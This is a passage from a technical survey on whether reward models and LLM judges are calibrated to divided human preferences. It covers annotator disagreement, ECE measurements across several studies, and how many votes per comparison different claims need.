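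Even this condition doesn't guarantee correct predictions on individual pairs. If the two groups swap preferences on another equally large set of pairs, each group picks A 60% of the time overall. A constant prediction of 0.60 is calibrated within both groups, although it is 30 points off for each group on every pair. *Multicalibration*, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe as a generalisation, requires calibration in every subgroup that an efficient procedure can identify. For preferences, these subgroups could combine kinds of people with kinds of prompt.

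Each added group increases the number of labels needed. With ten bins and a win rate of 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.037 on 1,000 labels. Dividing those labels among ten groups raises the expected ECE to about 0.12 in each group. Restoring the original precision would take 1,000 labels per group, and combinations of age, country and education produce more than ten groups.

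Recorded traits may also predict preferences poorly. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that demographic and ideological attributes explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes models that avoid fixed groups by learning a representation of each annotator, but these models need several labels from each person.

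Many datasets lack the necessary information. Jha needed datasets in which two kinds of annotator had judged the same items, and only two of the four he examined were usable. In PRISM, each conversation has a single participant. A developer who knew each participant's group could still compute calibration within groups from such data, but a difference between groups might come from their prompts rather than their tastes.

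### Why annotators split

A model can predict disputes only if something in the text makes people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such causes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also released the individual judgements for both datasets, which had previously been available only in aggregate.

The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. The researchers listed ten causes of disagreement, based on 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause, and a pair can have several causes.

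| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one response complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both refuse differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

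An underspecified task has several reasonable readings. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, it described itself as a server in one response and displayed a command prompt in the other. Zhang and colleagues report that such ambiguity, together with style differences such as length and complexity, influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

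The table is good evidence that disputed pairs often differ in ways people could reasonably disagree about, but weaker evidence about why these annotators disagreed. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a plausible reason for a split even if one annotator was careless. The list also has no category for careless annotators, since "errors" refers to mistakes in the responses. With samples this small, the percentages could easily be off by ten percentage points.

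Repeated judgements would be a better test. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that persistent differences between people can be measured by comparing two rates: how often different annotators disagree, and how often one annotator disagrees with her own earlier choice. If p_i is annotator i's own probability of picking A, and repeated choices are independent, the first rate minus the second equals

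2 × Var(p_i)

where Var is the variance across annotators. In the example with two halves at 0.9 and 0.3, different annotators disagree 48% of the time and the same annotator 30% of the time. If everybody had the same probability of 0.60, both rates would be 48%.

The difference would include persistent mistakes as well as persistent tastes, so it wouldn't show who is right. Few preference datasets contain the repeated judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has them, but each participant judged answers to their own queries, so there are no votes from a second person to compare.

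### Tests of reward models and judges

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's output could identify pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. For Bradley-Terry models, they measured the distance between the predicted probability and 0.50 and treated a small distance as a sign of dispute.

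Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
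| Mean and spread, all votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models were slightly worse than guessing at identifying disputed pairs. Training on every vote instead of the majority vote lowered the average probability assigned to the chosen response on agreed MultiPref pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, but it didn't help the model identify disputed pairs. Less extreme probabilities can improve calibration to individual annotators without adding any resolution.

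Part of the problem is that a single probability can't distinguish indifference from conflict. The right Bradley-Terry probability is 0.50 both when everyone thinks two responses are equally good and when half the annotators strongly prefer each. On HelpSteer2, the average score gap from a reward model that predicts ratings was 1.57 on agreed preferences. It fell to 1.34 on strongly disputed pairs and much further, to 0.86, on agreed ties.

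The two more successful models predict a distribution of scores for each response. One gives a mean and a spread, and the other gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 5. They identified disputed pairs better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.648 means that, given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, they ranked the disputed pair as more likely to be disputed only about 65% of the time. A developer who used them to remove disputed pairs would also remove many agreed ones.

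Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, saw a similar pattern in hate-speech detection. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels slightly improved ECE and the Brier score. Confidence fell somewhat on disputed texts but mostly remained high, which they attribute partly to having only three to five annotators per text.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often an LLM judge named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it did so on 73.1% of agreed preferences, 76.0% of strongly disputed pairs and 42.6% of agreed ties. The HelpSteer2 figures were 64.6%, 65.0% and 51.9%. The judge didn't use ties to mark disputes. But if 60% of people prefer one response, naming it the winner is reasonable, so these verdicts don't show whether the judge's probabilities would have been closer to 0.50 for disputed pairs.

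The judge's verdicts did lean consistently one way in disputes about refusals. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge picked the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A benchmark that uses such a judge would penalise a developer's decision to have its model refuse, even where people disagree about that decision.

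### Later tests

The newer evidence is mixed, and most of it doesn't measure exactly the same ability. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label, using five test sets that included HelpSteer2. They compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, which were trained on problems with checkable answers, to ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

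On 200 highly disputed items per task, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the vote shares in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of training harms the prediction of disagreement. But the minority share on these items was always between a third and a half, so a model that answered 0.50 every time would always be within 17 percentage points. A model can therefore do well on this test by hedging, whether or not it can identify disputed items.

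A better test of whether a model knows which comparisons are disputed is the correlation between predicted and actual variance, p(1 − p), on a random sample. Reasoning models won 40% of their matchups with ordinary chat models, which was not a statistically significant difference. Asking the chat models to reason step by step brought their predictions closer to the vote shares in about 70% of matchups. Showing the models five examples made their HelpSteer2 predictions worse in every matchup. These win rates only rank the methods, so even the best one may predict disagreement poorly.

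In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study reward models that give each response a mean score and a spread. They prove that preference data alone can't determine the scale of these numbers. For example, if two responses have means of 2 and 1, and each has a spread of 1, the first wins with probability 0.76. Multiplying all four numbers by ten doesn't change that probability.

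Despite this result, the spreads could still help find disputes, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change which responses have the largest. But the estimated means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spreads added little information beyond the means. Fang and colleagues weakened the correlation by also training on labels from other models that rated each response good, normal or bad. The resulting spreads may therefore partly reflect how those models score responses rather than how much humans disagree.

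*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports more direct evidence. Its reward model can produce a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often on HelpSteer2 examples where human ratings differed more. This trend across groups of examples doesn't show how reliably the model identifies a single disputed pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains judges on the distribution of preferences.

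Disagreement among models may also help identify disputed comparisons. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models classified texts that human coders had also classified. In the studies with more reliable coding, the average agreement of 13 models with a held-out coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. On texts that divided people, the models also disagreed more with each other, and most changed their answers more when the researchers slightly altered the prompt. This still needs to be tested for preferences, since models trained on similar preference data could all favour the same response on a disputed pair.

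### Reproducing the split with several reward functions

The weighted set of reward functions that Halpern and colleagues train has to meet a criterion that the constant model would fail. With p̂ as the total weight of the functions that prefer A, and p* as the fraction of annotators who do, the set is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses. In the opening example, giving 70% of the weight to A on every pair has an error of 0.04, which is exactly the grouping loss.

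Their main theorem is that a set of reward functions of size proportional to 1/ε is always enough, however many annotators there are. This follows from a random sampling argument. If each annotator's preferences correspond to one reward function, and a developer drew k annotators at random and weighted their functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair would be p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 percentage points. Since that is the average over all possible draws, at least one set of 25 must do at least as well.

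The theorem shows that a small set exists, but developers can't observe annotators' complete reward functions and so can't draw the sample. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, under a standard assumption, even with one prompt and known vote shares. They therefore build the set one reward model at a time, readjusting the weights after each addition. The first model fits the vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining error.

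The experiments used sets of up to eight reward models, built from Llama-3-8B, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose annotators are scoring models rather than people. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower squared error than any single reward function could achieve. Improvements tapered off at around six models.

That comparison favors the mixture because it treats a single reward function as putting all its weight on one response. On a 70–30 pair, the single function's error therefore can't be below 0.3², or 0.09, though a single Bradley-Terry model that gives a probability of 0.70 would have no error. In the opening example, the lowest possible error for a single function is 0.13, and even the constant 70% prediction would have a lower error. The experiment shows that a mixture represents disagreement better than a single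 ranking does, but not that the mixture can identify which pairs are disputed.

A mixture of reward functions has an advantage over a single probability, because each reward function is a consistent point of view that developers can use to train a separate chatbot. These viewpoints needn't belong to real groups of people. Infinitely many combinations of individual preferences produce the same vote shares, so researchers can't identify the true combination without knowing which annotator gave each label.

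### Whose disagreement is it?

All of these methods take the annotators' votes as the target, and critics can object that those votes depend partly on who happened to be hired and what instructions they were given. In MultiPref, length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the diverging pairs. If the guidelines had told annotators to choose the shorter of two correct answers, many of those splits would probably have disappeared without any change in people's tastes. Leaving the instruction open is also a choice, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which asked for overall preference and deliberately didn't present more personalised answers as better.

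Changing the annotators can also change the labels. On the MT-Bench benchmark, Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts on 246 items where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different labels on 30.5% of items and opposite winners on 8.5%. Some of this could be chance, as with the similar comparison on MultiPref. The rankings of six chatbots were still the same under both groups' labels, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. That cancellation can't be relied on when measuring a model's calibration on disputed pairs, which depends on the vote share for each kind of pair.

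This objection rules out describing a model as calibrated to "human preferences" in general, but the forecast is still useful for the group it covers, just as an opinion poll of one country is informative about that country even if its neighbours disagree. A developer can test the claim that "70% of these crowdworkers, following these instructions, would pick A". The forecast doesn't determine what a chatbot should do, however. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested questions a neutral answer may be better than one that mirrors the population.

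A developer can check whether the forecast applies to other people with a modest new sample. If the model gives A a probability of 0.70 on 200 pairs and the new users pick A on only 100 of them, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. She can also adjust for a different mix of people if the original labels record each annotator's group, but not from the pooled rate alone. For example, if one group prefers A at a rate of 0.9 and another at 0.3, an even mix gives 0.60, and a mix with 80% from the first group gives 0.78.

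## What have measurements of reward models and LLM judges found?

Published calibration errors for reward models and LLM judges range from about 0.03 to 0.27. These figures can't be ranked, because researchers scored different kinds of prediction against different kinds of label. The biggest difference is between tests with verified answers, such as the correct solution to a maths problem, and tests on disputed preferences. A model can do well on tests with verified answers and still be badly overconfident on disputed preferences.

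### Verified answers: rating one response at a time

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models that give each response a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9 instead of a single score. A language model reads the prompt and the response, and the researchers take the probabilities it gives to the nine digits as its next word, rescaled to add up to 1. Training maximises the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one:

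P(chosen wins) = Σ_s p(s) × P(rejected response is rated below s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the chosen response is rated s. If the chosen response has an even chance of a 6 or an 8 and the rejected one is certain to get a 7, the chosen response wins with probability 0.50. If both are certain to get a 7, the formula gives each a 0 probability of winning. A developer comparing these probabilities with human choices would first have to decide how to split the probability of a tie between the two responses.

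The paper's calibration test apparently avoids this problem by looking at single responses. The researchers grouped the ratings into three tiers, bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9), and compared the models' tiers on RewardBench with the correct ones, which GPT-4o and humans had verified. They tested the underlying language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, and two reward models built from it, one trained only on preference pairs and the other on pairs plus tier labels.

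| Model | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.6% | 0.267 | – |
| Trained on pairs | 81.0% | 0.106 | 91.3% |
| Trained on pairs and tiers | 90.9% | 0.052 | 88.9% |

The paper credits the tier labels with preventing overconfidence, but the improvement may come mainly from accuracy. Between the first row and the last, ECE fell by 21.5 percentage points while accuracy rose by 21.3. If all three models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence would be the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is 96%, 92% and 96%. The last model would then have about the same average confidence as the untrained one, and would be better calibrated only because it was more accurate.

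The tier labels also gave the last model an advantage over the others. GPT-4o scored the training responses on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers converted the average score into a tier, correcting the labels by hand where a maths or coding answer was wrong. GPT-4o also helped verify the test labels, so part of the gain could come from learning GPT-4o's threshold between normal and good.

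A low error on tiers doesn't show that a model's preference probabilities are right. If two responses are both good, their tier doesn't indicate which one people would choose. Training on tiers also made the model slightly worse at picking the better response in RewardBench pairs (last column).

The gap in accuracy between verified answers and human preferences is much larger. The model trained on pairs picked the right response in 91.3% of RewardBench pairs but 63.9% of pairs in PPE Preference, a benchmark of human preferences. If its average confidence matched its accuracy on RewardBench and stayed the same on PPE Preference, it would be overconfident there by about 27 percentage points.

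*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that a distribution with several peaks could represent annotators who disagree. That is possible in principle. If 70% of annotators rate response A a 9, 30% rate it a 1, and everyone rates response B a 5, the formula correctly gives A a 0.70 chance of beating B. But the calibration test assumes one correct tier per response, so it can't show whether the model learns such distributions.

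### Verified answers: finding the correct one of four

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four responses to each prompt, of which one is correct. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

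P(response i is best) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)]

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials. This is presumably a slip in notation, because reward scores can be negative and adding a constant to all four shouldn't change the probabilities.)

The paper computes ECE by treating each of a prompt's four responses as a separate prediction. It sorts all the predictions into ten equal-width bins by probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of responses that were correct. This gives a lower ECE than the usual method, which counts only the response with the highest probability.

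Suppose a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the favourite is correct 70% of the time. Checking only the favourites gives an error of 0.27. When all four responses count, the favourites make up a quarter of the predictions. The rest have an average probability of 0.01 but are correct 10% of the time, a gap of 0.09. The pooled ECE is therefore

0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.135

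which is half as large. With only two responses, the two methods would give the same result, so an ECE from RewardBench 2 isn't comparable with one from pairs.

Thies and colleagues chart the scores of the ten best-calibrated models and find that these models also tend to be accurate. Across the models, calibration was most closely related to the overall leaderboard score, though the two rankings didn't match completely. They conclude that calibration measures a quality that accuracy doesn't.

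Calibration error is related to accuracy partly through arithmetic. If several models have an average confidence of 0.90 in the responses they prefer, one that is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and one that is right 85% of the time by only 5. The differences in calibration error that accuracy doesn't explain may have little to do with how well the models judge responses. Two reward models can rank every response identically and still have different calibration errors because one spreads its scores more widely. Fitting a temperature to each model before comparing them would remove that difference.

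The relation also varied with the type of question. It was strongest for safety questions and for Focus, a category that tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and focus allow degrees of correctness, so confidence can follow quality more gradually, whereas a small slip makes a maths answer wrong. If the ECE covers all categories together, the pattern could also arise because categories with more questions influence it more, and so correlate with it more strongly whatever they test.

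Thies and colleagues prove that a reward model can be calibrated for finding the best response but not for comparing pairs, and vice versa. For example, suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, A, C, and the rest C, A, B. A reward model that gives all three the same score correctly predicts that each is the favorite of a third of people. But it also predicts that half of people prefer A to C, when two thirds do. RewardBench 2 can't reveal this kind of error, because it identifies one correct response and doesn't rank the other three.

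### Simulated disagreement: teaching a judge to predict vote shares

*Judging with Confidence* trains LLM judges to state the share of annotators who would prefer response B. The researchers simulated the annotators by asking Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose between two responses while playing a randomly drawn persona, and counted each answer as one vote. Each of the 1,000 test pairs has ten votes.

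They gave two training methods the same budget of 50,000 votes. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the judge learned to reproduce the vote share for 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. In *reinforcement learning*, the judge saw 50,000 pairs with one vote each. It wrote a probability p for each pair and received a reward based on the Brier score,

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. An answer without a readable probability earned nothing. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the judge does best by stating the true share, even though it never sees more than one vote on a pair. A second version used the log loss instead, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

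The table gives results for two judges. *Squared error* is the average squared difference between a judge's probability and the share of the ten votes.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Squared error | Brier score | Qwen-2.5-7B: ECE | Squared error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Ask after step-by-step reasoning | 0.087 | 0.107 | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.197 |
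| Share of 30 repeated runs | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.151 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.221 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.089 | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, log loss | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

The paper reports that trained judges had 4–45% lower ECE and 18–51% lower squared error than an untrained judge that states a probability without reasoning. Temperature scaling is a fairer baseline because it also learns from labelled data, though it fits only one parameter. The best trained judge's squared error was 9% lower than temperature scaling's for Gemma and 24% lower for Qwen.

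For Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in the table, and asking for a probability after reasoning did about as well as the best training method. With 1,000 test pairs, differences of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance. But the judge trained with reinforcement learning had a clearly better Brier score, and it agreed with the majority of personas on 87% of pairs, compared with 81% after temperature scaling. The training made the judge better at telling pairs apart, which ECE doesn't measure.

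The ECE column is also hard to interpret because its reference is probably the majority of the ten votes, and a lower ECE against a majority reference isn't necessarily better. The evidence is the Brier score, which seems to use the same reference. If it were computed on all ten votes, it would exceed the squared error by the average of π̄(1 − π̄), where π̄ is the vote share, and this amount would be the same for every method. For Gemma, the excess varies from about 0.02 to 0.04, which is too much for a constant.

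The squared error doesn't have this problem, and it shows that even the best judge is a rough guide to individual pairs. Its squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Noise from having only ten votes per pair can account for at most 0.025 of the squared error, so the judge's typical distance from the true share is at least 23 points.

Running the judge 30 times and counting its verdicts worked worse than asking it once to reason and then give a probability. This is unsurprising, since repeated runs measure how much one model's verdict varies, and a model can give the same verdict every time on a pair that people disagree about.

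The researchers conclude that a judge learns more from many pairs with one vote each than from fewer pairs with ten votes each, because varied prompts matter more than precise labels. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the training method also differed between the two groups. Fine-tuning treats the probability as text, so when the right answer is 0.70, it doesn't penalise 0.10 more than 0.60 for being further away. The result also depends on the reward used in reinforcement learning. With the log loss, reinforcement learning had a higher squared error than fine-tuning for Qwen and a higher ECE for both judges. The researchers suggest that the log loss made training unstable because it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

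Training also reduced position bias. When the researchers swapped the two responses, the untrained Qwen judge's probabilities differed by an average of 35 percentage points from what consistency would require. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward reduced this gap to just under 10 points. The remaining gap is about as large as the trained judge's ECE, though the paper calls the result near-perfect.

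It is unclear how well these results transfer to people, because the personas come from a single model and the judges were trained on data from the same source that supplied the test labels. The researchers also tested the Gemma judge's accuracy, but not its calibration, on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three human experts. It matched the majority label 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4.

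The paper also tested the judges on JudgeBench, whose questions have verifiable answers. The Gemma judge scored 46.6% and the Qwen judge 44.9%, similar to Gemini-1.5-pro's 44.6%. The researchers combined verdicts from both orders of the answers, so guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%. They again measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether a judge that learned to predict divided votes is also suitably certain when an answer is provably right.

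### Human votes: eight judges on chatbot comparisons

Kargi and Salinas ran the largest test against human votes. They had eight judges each make about 25,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from LMArena, a public voting site. Each comparison has one human vote, so the reference is one person's choice rather than a panel's majority.

The judges could distinguish close comparisons from clear ones to some extent. When neither the judge nor the voter called a tie, they agreed 53% of the time if the gap between the judge's marks for the two answers was close to zero, and 85% of the time if it exceeded four points.

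Fitting the conversion from marks to probabilities reduced the ECE of Qwen3-32B, the best-calibrated of the eight judges, from 0.14 to 0.03. If about 10,000 comparisons remained after excluding ties, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.01 by chance, so some of the remaining 0.03 is real error.

The fitted score of 0.03 is the meaningful one, because the 0.14 depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Before fitting, the formula treats a gap of one mark as one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a four-mark gap gives a probability of 0.98. If the same judge had marked out of 100, its unfitted probabilities would have been far more extreme and its ECE much higher, even though its marks carried the same information about the answers.

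Kargi and Salinas then used the fitted probabilities to estimate *Elo ratings*, a scale for ranking players or chatbots on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The usual method counts each of the judge's verdicts as a full win. This exaggerates the gaps between chatbots for the same reason that majority votes exaggerate agreement among annotators. If 60% of people prefer one chatbot's answers but a judge favours it 80% of the time, the judge's verdicts give it a lead of 241 points, while the human votes give it a lead of 70.

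Counting a win as, say, 0.68 of a point when the judge's fitted probability is 0.68 largely fixes this. Averaged over the eight judges, the error in a chatbot's rating fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points. For two equal chatbots, an error of 46 points would change the predicted win rate from 50% to about 57%, and an error of 18 points would change it to about 53%. The order of the chatbots barely changed, so the fitted probabilities mainly correct the distances between their ratings.

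Which of the eight judges is best depends on the measure. Qwen3-32B had the lowest ECE, but its chance-corrected agreement with individual votes was the second lowest (a kappa of 0.16). Qwen3.5-27B had the highest agreement (0.23) and the smallest rating error after fitting (13.6 points, compared with 16.7 for Qwen3-32B).

A judge can also produce accurate ratings without accurate probabilities for single comparisons. Each chatbot appears in about 900 comparisons per judge, so overconfidence on some prompts and underconfidence on others can cancel out in the average.

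The paper also gives each rating an interval meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. The researchers randomly split the chatbots into two groups. For each of the 27 chatbots in the first group, they divide the rating error by an estimate of its sampling variation. They multiply the 26th smallest ratio by the sampling variation of each chatbot in the second group to get the half-width of its interval. The median width was 74 to 143 points with fitted probabilities, depending on the judge, and 132 to 261 points when each verdict counted as a full win. The intervals contained the human rating 92–96% of the time.

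Those intervals assume that new chatbots resemble the old ones. The width of every interval depends on the second largest of 27 ratios, so a few unusual chatbots can determine it. Kargi and Salinas also repeated the analysis on a larger LMArena collection and on ComparIA, a French government voting site, and report that the Qwen judges failed in some cases when the collection changed. They advise developers to recheck the relation between marks and votes and recompute the intervals for each new source of comparisons. All eight judges have openly available weights, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to the strongest closed models.

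### Human rankings of parties and films

Thies and colleagues also measured calibration on rankings that have no right answer, but they used small prediction models rather than reward models for text. One dataset contains 170 people's rankings of six German political parties, and another contains 602 rankings of 15 films.

The best-calibrated method on pairs trained a separate classifier for each pair of items and adjusted the classifiers' probabilities with Platt scaling. The distribution over full rankings built from those pairwise probabilities was poorly calibrated. Plackett-Luce models, which give each item one score as a reward model does, were also generally poorly calibrated.

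The party dataset is too small to support many of these findings. Each test used a fifth of the data, or 34 people. With so few people, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.2 if its predictions spread over all ten bins. Thies and colleagues suggest treating a pairwise ECE above 0.1 as clear evidence of poor calibration, but that threshold is reliable only with far more people. The film results are somewhat more reliable because each test used about 120 rankings.

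### Comparing the scores

| Study | Models | What the model predicts | Reference | Labels per item | Bins | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Qwen-2.5-32B and two reward models built from it | Quality tier, apparently of one response | Verified tier | One | 10 | 0.267; 0.106 and 0.052 after training |
| Thies and colleagues | Bradley-Terry reward models | Which of four responses is correct | Benchmark answer | One | 10 of equal width, with all four responses pooled | Shown in a chart |
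| *Judging with Confidence* | Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B | Share of personas preferring B | Apparently the majority of simulated votes | Ten | Not in the main text | 0.083 to 0.217 |
| Kargi and Salinas | Qwen3-32B | Whether a voter picks the same response | One human vote, without ties | One | Not in the main text | 0.14; 0.03 after fitting |

The 0.03 in the last row doesn't show that Qwen3-32B is better calibrated than the trained Gemma judge, which has 0.088. If people split 70–30 on each pair and a judge correctly gives 0.70, its calibration error is zero against single votes, apart from chance variation, but 0.20 against the majority of ten votes, with ties broken at random. So the same judge could come first or last in the table, depending on which study tested it.

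Two ECE scores from the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable. On RewardBench, Shen and colleagues' reward model had an ECE of 0.183 before they swapped any training labels, and the untrained Qwen-2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.267. The first score measures calibration on choices between two responses, while the second apparently measures calibration on quality judgments of single responses.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the reference and the bins stay the same. In both judge studies, fitting a single number to labelled data reduced ECE. It fell from 0.14 to 0.03 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.129 to 0.083 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.210 to 0.153 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The starting values for the last two were calculated from the probabilities each judge gave to its possible verdicts. The fit left all three judges' choices of winner essentially unchanged, so much of the original error came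 from the scale of the probabilities rather than from poor judgement about the responses.

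## How many labels per comparison does each claim need?

The number of votes a test set needs per pair depends on the claim. Kargi and Salinas had one vote per pair, and *Judging with Confidence* had ten. One is enough to measure calibration across a dataset, and two are enough to estimate how far a model's predictions are from the annotators' splits on average. Checking the prediction for one particular pair takes about a hundred.

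### One label: calibration and the Brier score

If one randomly drawn annotator labels each pair, the label (1 for response A, 0 for B) is a noisy but unbiased measurement of π, the share of the population that prefers A. ECE averages the labels over groups of pairs, so most of the noise cancels. More votes per pair would reduce the remaining noise, but the observed frequency in each group would still approach the same value.

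The Brier score also needs only one label per pair. Its expected value is the average of (f − π)² plus the Brier floor. The floor is the same for every model, so the expected difference between two models' scores is the difference between their average squared distances from the annotators' splits. A developer can therefore tell which of two reward models is closer to the splits without collecting a second vote on any pair. Tao and colleagues found that one label per pair is also enough to fit a temperature.

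One label per comparison can't show how far a model's predictions are from the true preference rates. A Brier score of 0.21 could come from a perfect model on pairs that split annotators 70–30, or from a model that always predicts 0.70 on an equal mix of 90–10 and 50–50 pairs.

### Two labels: the average distance from the annotators

A second independent vote on each pair separates these cases. Call the votes Y₁ and Y₂. For a given pair, f and π are fixed, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values:

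E[(f − Y₁)(f − Y₂)] = (f − E[Y₁]) × (f − E[Y₂]) = (f − π)²

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues use the same idea to estimate squared calibration error, but with two pairs in one bin instead of two votes on one pair.

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.70 on 1,000 pairs, half of which split 90–10 and half 50–50. The expected results are:

| Votes | Pairs | (f − Y₁)(f − Y₂) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
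| Both for A | 530 | 0.09 | 47.7 |
| One for each | 340 | −0.21 | −71.4 |
| Both for B | 130 | 0.49 | 63.7 |

The total is 40, so the average squared distance is 0.04 and the model's predictions are typically 20 percentage points from the true split, even though its ECE is zero. If every pair split 70–30, the counts would be 490, 420 and 90, and the total would be zero.

The distance also equals the Brier score minus half the rate at which the two votes disagree, here 0.21 − 0.34/2 = 0.04. A developer who knows both figures for the same pairs can calculate it without seeing the individual votes.

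With 1,000 pairs, a perfect model could easily score 0.013 by chance, so the method can't reliably detect typical errors below about 11 percentage points. More votes per pair make it more precise. If a share π̄ of m votes favours A, the estimate for that pair is

(f − π̄)² − π̄(1 − π̄)/(m − 1)

*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) develops corrected estimates of this kind for medical cases on which several experts gave a diagnosis.

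Both votes have to come from the same population. Suppose 90% of experts and 50% of crowdworkers prefer A on a *MultiPref* pair, and the model gives 0.70. Multiplying an expert's term by a crowdworker's then gives −0.04 on average, which can't be a squared distance because it is negative. The developer should combine votes only within each group. Removing outlying votes before release also makes the method invalid, because the remaining votes agree too often.

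No fixed number of votes per comparison, including two, gives an unbiased estimate of the average absolute distance, |f − π|, or of the accuracy ceiling. The expected value of anything calculated from m votes is a polynomial in π and therefore smooth, so it can't equal |f − π|, which has a corner at π = f.

### About a hundred labels: judging one pair

The distribution error that Baan and colleagues propose is an absolute distance, so it is too high when each item has few votes. On an evenly split pair, the correct prediction is 0.50. Five votes can only split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so the correct prediction misses the vote share by an average of

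0.625 × 0.1 + 0.3125 × 0.3 + 0.0625 × 0.5 = 0.19

The table gives the average distance for a perfect prediction on other pairs.

| True split | 5 votes | 10 votes | 20 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 70–30 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
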